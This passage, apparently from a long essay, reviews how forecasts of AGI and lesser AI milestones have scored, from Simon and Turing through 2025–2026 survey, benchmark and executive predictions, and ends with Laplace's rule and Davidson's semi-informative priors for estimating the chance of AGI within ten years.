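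Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating from the new evidence. Most gave dates for a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. One that used employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit a speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods adds only limited support, because most of them drew on data from one company. Some relied on what employees said about their own productivity, and METR considered its informal polls of Anthropic staff very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

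Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He agreed that forecast dates should move earlier, but he worried that some people were overreacting and thought they should have made much of the change months before.

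### What the heads of AI companies have said

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The table lists the best-known dated statements by these three executives, by Elon Musk, and by Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and runs no AI company.

| Who and when | Wording | Bar | Due | Position in November 2026 |
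|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | "less than five years from now" | AI vastly smarter than people | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, May 2022 | He would be "surprised" not to have it by 2029 | AGI | 2029 | Pending |
| Hinton, May 2023 | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" | AI that overtakes human intelligence | 2028 to 2043 | Pending |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), August 2023 | "could happen in two or three years" | Seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Disputed |
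| Musk, April 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | Smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed on most readings |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), September 2024 | Possibly in "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2035 | Pending |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | No deadline | Pending |
| Altman, January 2025 | "probably" during the president's term | AGI | January 2029 | Pending |
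| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | "three to five years" | All the cognitive abilities people have | January 2028 to January 2030 | Pending |

Only three of the nine forecasts have come due. Musk made the two that clearly missed, and in under four years he moved his date from 2025 to 2029 and then back to 2026. Amodei's 2023 statement is harder to judge. Chatbots can hold an educated conversation for an hour, but he said only that this "could" happen, and it is much less demanding than doing an educated person's work. His later statement gives 2026 as the earliest date, so it can't be counted as a miss when 2026 ends.

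This section omits Altman's famous remark about AGI in 2025 because it was barely a forecast. In November 2024 an interviewer asked him what he was excited about in 2025, and he answered "AGI" before mentioning that he was expecting a child. Headlines presented this as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2025. Like Minsky's quotation in *Life* magazine, the remark is more dramatic than anything Altman said at length.

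However, the table also shows that forecasts of AGI within ten years have become more common. The search for dated forecasts by leading researchers turned up hardly any that short from 1950 to 2019, but the heads of the largest AI companies have made them repeatedly since 2020. The common picture of experts promising AGI within a decade fits the 2020s better than the 1960s.

### Claims that AGI is already here

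In 2026 some people said that AGI already existed. In January two partners at Sequoia Capital, an investor in AI companies, declared that it had arrived and defined it as the ability to "figure things out". In February the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. They said that it is unfair to require a machine to be good at everything when no human is, and that current systems do well in many fields where success would count as evidence of intelligence in a person.

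One reply is that these systems lack abilities that every healthy adult has. Dan Hendrycks, Gary Marcus and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. An employee who forgot each day's work overnight would not keep her job, even if she did very well in exams.

The METR report also counts against the claim if AGI has to match experts at their work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training new models, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers still control the work and use AI mainly as an assistant.

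Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, thinks the term "AGI" is no longer useful. He told *The Guardian* that it made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but that today's systems are already fairly general. Some forecast dates may therefore pass without agreement on whether the forecaster was right.

### How this wave compares with the earlier ones

#### Measured trends

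Moravec could extrapolate only the price of computing. Forecasters can now also use METR's time horizons and the amount of computing used to train the largest models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that this amount had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

The method the AI Futures Project used in August still depends heavily on judgement. A "speed-up" of 2 means that programmers with AI work twice as fast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Based on a METR study, he considered 1.04 to be roughly the lowest plausible value for the speed-up at the time. Starting there, the amount above 1 has to grow from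 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and gives spring 2030. This difference of about two years reflects only uncertainty about the starting point. The date could be much later if programmers' work stops speeding up before the factor reaches 20.

#### Probabilities and revisions

Herbert Simon stated what machines would do within twenty years without giving probabilities. Most forecasters outside the AI companies now give probabilities for a range of years, as I. J. Good did more roughly. Their forecasts can be scored more fairly but take longer to prove wrong. Those that assume no deliberate slowdown also no longer apply if governments or companies do slow down.

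Forecasters also revise their forecasts in public more often than they used to. Good changed his date without explaining why, and Moravec listed his own changes decades afterwards, whereas the AI Futures Project gives reasons for its changes every few months. But someone who updates her forecast just before each deadline may never have to admit a miss. Keeping the old forecasts and checking them addresses this problem. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%.

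#### How many forecasters there are

Between 1950 and 1973, three named researchers gave a secure date for something like human-level AI. Today thousands of people answer surveys, and the survey dates also moved earlier after ChatGPT. One person's enthusiasm matters less among so many people, but they often react to the same news. In November 2026 Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of one report about one company. If METR has misread Anthropic's data, many forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

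#### Money and warnings

Commercial incentives are much stronger than in the 1960s, when researchers mostly needed to impress government funders. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November 2026, in what might be the largest such sale ever. Investors will presumably pay more for the shares if they believe AI is about to transform the economy.

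The same companies have been asking for a slowdown. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed. A company that only wanted to sell more AI would have little obvious reason to ask for this.

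But warnings can also benefit a company. They can advertise how capable its product is, and a leading firm may gain from rules that hold back its rivals. Warnings are also not new. In 1970, Good was already proposing an association to deal with the dangers. Better evidence comes from METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access to their models. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated how much progress was accelerating.

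### The case that little has changed

Sceptics think forecasts based on the new charts repeat an old mistake. Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction. The measurements it relied on came largely from software tasks with clear goals and checkable results, so inferring general intelligence from them may repeat the first-step fallacy. If Yann LeCun is right that language models lack something researchers have yet to invent, faster progress on software will bring that invention closer only if AI can help find it.

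The sales figures do not settle the matter either. Anthropic's coding tool reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. This shows that customers find it useful. But the expert system R1 was also saving its owner a great deal of money shortly before progress on such systems stalled. (Today's tools do cover a far wider range of work.)

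Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led work on self-driving cars at Tesla, raised a practical objection in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that AI agents could not yet do an employee's job and would need about a decade of work, partly because they couldn't keep learning from what they were told. His experience with cars had taught him that a system can give a convincing demonstration long before it is reliable. He said that each improvement in the success rate, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and so on, takes about as much work as the one before. He had taken a nearly perfect ride in a self-driving car more than ten years earlier, and such cars were still rare.

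METR's measurements of Opus 4.5 fit this objection. The model could complete tasks that take people almost five hours half the time, but only tasks of under half an hour four times in five. For work where one failure in a hundred is too many, the usable length would be shorter still. On the other hand, software work is easier to check and retry than driving, and Karpathy spoke before the faster progress of 2026.

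Karpathy's forecast also shows how far opinion has moved. A decade from 2025 is 2035, seven years earlier than the latest survey median for HLMI. His interview still made him a leading voice for caution, though in 1972 someone who expected human-level AI within ten years would have been among the most optimistic people in the field.

### What falls due by 2030

| Date | Forecast | What a miss would show |
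|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher is likely, and TED-AI has a 35% to 65% chance | Moderate evidence against the first forecast, little against the second; both lapse if there is a deliberate slowdown |
| End of 2027 | Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | AGI by then would refute him outright |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher | Little, since Altman said that the company might fail completely |
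| 2028 | Shane Legg: an even chance of minimal AGI | Little on its own |
| 2028 | Metaculus: an even chance of "weakly general AI" | Little, and perhaps only that nobody ran the test |
| End of 2028 | Mowshowitz: surprised if nothing is close to a superhuman AI researcher | Fairly strong evidence that he overestimated the pace, if nobody slowed down |
| January 2029 | Altman: AGI probably built by the end of the president's term | Moderate evidence against him |
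| End of 2029 | Ray Kurzweil: a computer passes his version of the Turing test | He loses the bet |
| 2029 | Musk: surprised if there is no AGI | A third missed date for powerful AI |
| January 2030 | Hassabis: end of his range of three to five years | Moderate evidence against him |
| End of 2030 | Vernor Vinge: surprised if superhuman intelligence comes later | Strong evidence against a forecast made 37 years earlier |

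## How forecasts of AI milestones have scored

Nobody can yet say who was right about the date of AGI, but many forecasts of lesser milestones can now be checked, and some were too early while others were too late. Herbert Simon expected a computer chess champion thirty years too soon, and car companies promised driverless fleets that did not appear on time. In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters greatly underestimated what language models would soon achieve. Forecasters who scored well on near-term milestones disagree about when AGI will arrive, so their scores help little in choosing between AGI dates.

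### Chess and the imitation game

In the 1957 speech in which he spoke of "a visible future", Simon also made four predictions with a ten-year deadline. The best known was that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1967 the best program, written at MIT, played like an ordinary club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the milestone took forty years instead of ten. Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from 1933. If that proof counts, this milestone also took about forty years.

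Other founders of the field were too hopeful about chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and Levy won. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, was too pessimistic about that board game. He told *Wired* in 2014 that machines might need another ten years to beat the top players, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, less than two years later.

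Alan Turing's 1950 forecast was more exact than Simon's. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. He thought it would need storage for about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which is close to the memory of a good home computer in 2000. As with Hans Moravec's forecasts, the hardware was ready on time but the software took longer than predicted.

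In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society announced that 33% of the judges had mistaken a chatbot for a human. But the chatbot's persona was a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its mistakes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, later ran more careful tests. In 2024 they reported that, after a five-minute chat with one partner, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and recognised real people as people only 67% of the time. In 2025 they used Turing's arrangement, in which the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and must say which is which. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it was not.

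Both figures from 2025 are above Turing's threshold, so his fifty-year forecast was about 24 years too early. That error is much smaller than Simon's relative to the length of the forecast. Turing also seems to have known that the test was easy. He said in a 1952 BBC discussion that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

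The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about 32 milestones as well as HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers. For each milestone, a random group of at least 24 researchers estimated when it would become feasible. Seven years after the survey, the writer Scott Alexander compared the dates by which they had given each milestone a 50% chance with what had happened, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He did the same for the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions word for word.

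| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2022 | When it happened, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
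| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

The 2016 respondents impressed Alexander. By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only the *Angry Birds* milestone fell outside their 90% confidence range.

However, a count of early and late milestones in mid-2023 is biased toward early ones, because a milestone that respondents had dated to 2026 could already have come early but could not yet be late. A fairer test uses only the eleven milestones whose 50% dates fell by the end of 2023. Alexander judged that AI had met five of them, close to the half expected if the 50% dates were sound.

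In 2023, Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, reached a similar verdict using the 10%, 50% and 90% dates together. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine milestones by February 2023, and he counted ten. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and about 0.29 if they had expected everything to come 1.5 times as fast.

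A score of 0.21 is still modest. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would have scored about 0.215 (0.3125 × 0.6875), but would have had to know in advance that AI would meet ten of them. The respondents therefore deserve credit for judging the overall pace, though they were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

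How well the forecasts scored also depends on which answers one uses. Alexander took his dates from respondents who were asked for years, and their date for the school essay was exactly right. Grace and colleagues pooled these answers with those of respondents who were asked for probabilities, which moves the forecast date to 2026 for the essay and 2024 for the Python code. The graders also disagreed, since Levermore thought AI could not yet write the essay in February 2023.

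The respondents' most distant dates have done worst. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the top student scored 90. If that result is sound, the 2016 respondents' forecast was about 25 years too late. They expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in the 2060s. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. By the summer she thought that she had clearly been wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

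### Future dates for past events

The respondents of 2022 did much worse on the same list. They forecast the poker milestone for 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. They forecast simple Python code for 2025, although Alexander judged that AI had been writing it since 2021. 80,000 Hours gives the survey's Python forecast as 2027, probably because it pools the two forms of the question. By June 2023 nine milestones had come earlier than these respondents expected, and none had come on time or late. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

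The respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include questions about the past. Alexander checked this using five milestones that, according to his three judges, no system had met until OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey closed. The respondents had predicted that these five were between four and ten years away, similar to their forecasts for the other tasks that sounded hard.

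Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty. If a task sounds moderately hard, they say six years, whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. The answers partly fit this explanation, which implies that predicted dates should have moved six years later between the two surveys. The typical date moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the good results of 2016 were partly luck, because "six years" happened to be a good answer that year.

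The graders' standards may explain some of the failure. The poker milestone refers to a tournament with thousands of entrants, but Pluribus played at tables of six. Another milestone required AI to answer any easily searchable question better than an expert with internet access, and the ChatGPT of 2022 often made facts up. A strict judge could have ruled that AI had met neither. But strictness alone can't explain why researchers given the same description of the poker milestone predicted 2019 in the first survey and 2027 in the second.

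### Benchmark contests after GPT-3

Benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, leave less room for argument. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
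|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given almost no chance to scores as high as the actual results on MATH and MMLU. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and Steinhardt had thought the forecasts were too high. He believed that most AI researchers would have predicted lower scores. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score for 2026. They gave about a 25% chance that it would be above 50%, and a Google model reached that level four years early.

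The MATH result came out on the day the contest closed. The record was still about 7% the day before, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic if the contest had closed then. A single deadline is a poor test of a forecaster when progress comes in jumps like this.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports better results for the second year. Both outcomes fell well inside the ranges Steinhardt had registered in July 2022, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The forecasters from his original contest again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, when Steinhardt thought that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. The people who did well that year had followed the research and raised their expectations after the surprise. However, Steinhardt was evaluating his own forecasts along with the others,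 and he had only two results.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

A larger test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those were about what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

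| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But the four misses were not independent, because all depended on how fast language models would improve.

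The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but machines removed only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and a simple formula that extended the current trend beat the typical individual in either group.

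The forecasts of the institute's newer panel have also been too low so far. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three, so the improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest.

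In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This new record already exceeded the public's median forecast for December, which was 3 hours, and was less than half an hour below the medians of the experts and superforecasters.

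### Cars, radiologists and code

The best-known failures in the other direction concern the use of AI in the world.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | The company developing Ford's system closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer (Lyft), September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
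| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small paid service in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Geoffrey Hinton, late 2016 | AI better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | Demand for radiologists rose |
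| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Not true of the industry by September 2025 |

The car forecasts were more wrong about dates and scale than about whether the technology would work. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few cities. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. If that is right, the industry in 2030 will still be well short of the majority that Zimmer promised for his own company by 2021.

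Hinton told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would soon do better. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image reading, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, choose which scans to take and talk to patients, so a program that is excellent at one kind of scan may not replace any of them.

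Amodei's forecast is harder to grade because he did not say whose code he meant. Google, which uses AI heavily, had put its own share of AI-written code at well over 30% that April. In October Amodei said that 90% was true of many teams at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the claim and thought the share for the whole company was probably lower. The share of lines an AI writes also doesn't measure how much of the work it does. It can write nearly all the lines of a program while a person decides what the program should do, checks the code and discards much of it. The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole, but it came much closer than the forecasts about cars.

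### Two gradings of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than researchers in general did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

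| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
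| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts of benchmark scores were good, and much better than those of 2021. Some of the people who explained their low Cybench forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and many expected companies not to publish high scores. On SWE-bench, the forecast of 88% was higher than the 87% of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's own runs.

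Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did.

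Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how each question had turned out and chose the scoring method, so he left himself off the leaderboard. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff published their ranks among 413 forecasters, coming 10th, 16th and, in Daniel Kokotajlo's case, 41st. These are good results, but the questions covered the topics the project thinks about most.

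Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, which they had co-written. They estimated that the quantities they could measure were advancing at 65%, and later 75%, of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. The scenario forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. By December, the best OSWorld score had passed 65%, but no model had reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified.

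At 65% of the pace, events that take a year in the scenario take about 18 months. The 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would become 51, ending in mid-2029. At 75%, they would become 44, ending around December 2028. This conversion is rough because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, so a small early shortfall could lead to a larger delay later.

The authors concluded that their scenario had moved faster than actual events, and they had less reason to be generous than the makers of a product would. But they chose which predictions to count and how to combine them, so an outside grader could have arrived at a different percentage.

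### Whether test scores run ahead of use

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on benchmarks and overestimate what it will do in the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, has similarly suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

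The rule fits the forecasts about cars and radiologists, but comparing them with the benchmark forecasts is unfair. The failures in the table of cars, radiologists and code are famous remarks by individuals, several of whom were selling something, while the benchmark forecasts are mostly medians of large groups. A journalist who looked for bold remarks about benchmarks would probably find some that were too high.

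A better comparison uses forecasts that the same people made about both. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, but they predicted about half the revenue that the companies earned and more than three times as much public concern as there was. Sales are a measure of use, so this survey is as much evidence against the rule as for it.

Forecasters have expected too much in a narrower set of cases, where a system must replace a person in a job and mistakes are dangerous. A programmer can check what a coding tool produces, but a driverless taxi has to be right nearly every time. Performance improved more slowly than forecasters expected on only one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, which measured how well a system copes with attempts to mislead it.

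### Whether skill on near milestones carries over

Outsiders can't yet choose an AGI date by following the people who forecast near-term milestones best, because those people have not clearly favoured one. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, and the later group's small advantage could easily have been chance. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on its 38 questions and opinions about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, though that result concerns risks rather than dates.

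The AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The similar scores of the two groups are a strong reason not to conclude that the world is roughly on track for that date, an inference the AI Futures Project describes as a naive reading. People can agree about next year's benchmark results but disagree about what the results mean. Lifland has had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI points out that much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI, and benchmark scores cannot settle that question.

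Chess shows the same problem. Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second and could only play chess, so someone who correctly predicted its 1997 victory would have learned little about when AGI would arrive.

Forecasters also seem to do best when they can extend a measured trend. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He was most accurate where he knew the subject well or could extrapolate numbers, and less accurate where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a topic was fashionable. The trend formula in the institute's tournament and the misses on Cybench fit this pattern. Forecasters of AGI also have to guess how far a trend must continue to reach it.

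Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts clearly beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but their advantage was only about 70% as large on AI questions as on questions in general. He concludes that forecasts of human-level AI still contain some information, and that people who discard them usually replace them with a worse guess.

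A small direct test of forecasts about AGI will come in 2030. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both groups will have almost perfect Brier scores if he does not, and very bad ones (0.98 and 0.83) if he does.

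## How far past failures should lower the probability of AGI within ten years

Past failures should lower the probability of AGI within ten years, but by much less than the number of failed forecasts suggests. No one has built AGI in the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop. Simple calculations based only on that fact give a probability between about 1% and 12% for the next ten years, but they leave out the abilities AI systems have gained since then. Today's forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may justify a higher probability. How much higher depends on how often leading researchers made similar forecasts before.

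### Why every expired forecast has failed

Until AGI arrives, every forecast that it would exist by a date now past must be wrong. This would be true whether AGI were one day or 500 years away. Every expired forecast of powered flight had also failed by 16 December 1903, the day before the Wright brothers flew. Sceptics have a perfect record for the same reason, since anyone who said in 1960 that AGI would not exist by 1990 was right even if their argument was bad.

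The absence of AGI is still evidence against the view that the problem was easy, because AGI could have arrived in 1980 and did not. The old forecasts also show how confident the forecasters were and how often they wrongly predicted that AGI was near.

The number of failed forecasts adds very little evidence against AGI within ten years, because forecasts of the same event fail together when it doesn't happen. The failures would be independent only if the forecasts had predicted different events.

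Forecasters also influence one another. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then n forecasts reveal the typical error about as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts would. A hundred forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about nine. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is probably high, since Muehlhauser could trace about 70% of one collection to three groups of people.

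### Laplace's rule of succession

A better method is to count years without AGI instead of failed forecasts. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for a run of failures. Suppose that AGI has a constant but unknown chance p of arriving in any given year.

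1. Before seeing any evidence, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. For a particular value of p, the chance of n years without AGI is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. Average this over all values of p. The result is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).
4. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m years without AGI is 1/(n + m + 1).
5. Divide the second result by the first. After n years without AGI, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance that AGI arrives within those m years is m/(n + m + 1).

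Between 1956 and 2026 there were 70 years of failure. The chance of AGI in the next ten is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

The formula gives misleading results when people count forecasts instead. After a hundred failed forecasts, the chance that the next one is right would be 1/102, or about 1%. Once all 1,300 predictions in the AI Impacts database had expired, the chance would be 1/1,302, or 1/414 without the 888 that came from one online poll. Leaving out that poll would triple the apparent chance of AGI, which makes no sense.

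The estimate also depends on the year the count starts. Starting in 1945, around the time of the first digital computers, gives an 11% chance of AGI in the next ten years, while starting in 2000 gives 27%.

The rule's main fault is that it starts out too optimistic. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, points out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) that anyone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. Those odds are unreasonably high for an ambitious research project. Seventy years of failure don't fully correct for them, so 12% is probably too high as an estimate from past failure alone.

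The early figures also depend on an arbitrary unit. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. (The choice hardly matters by 2026, when months give 12.5% for the next ten years and years give 12.3%.)

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its starting assumption. He defined AGI as software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and whether AGI existed yet. She doesn't know what AI systems can do, but she knows that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. A prior is a probability held before looking at the evidence, and a "semi-informative" prior uses a little general knowledge of this kind.

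Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* (2022) explains the model as a series of trials, in which each calendar year is one attempt at building AGI. The user chooses a start date, a definition of a trial, and the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Another setting controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate, but it makes little difference to Davidson's central result within the range he finds reasonable.

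If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of AGI in the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

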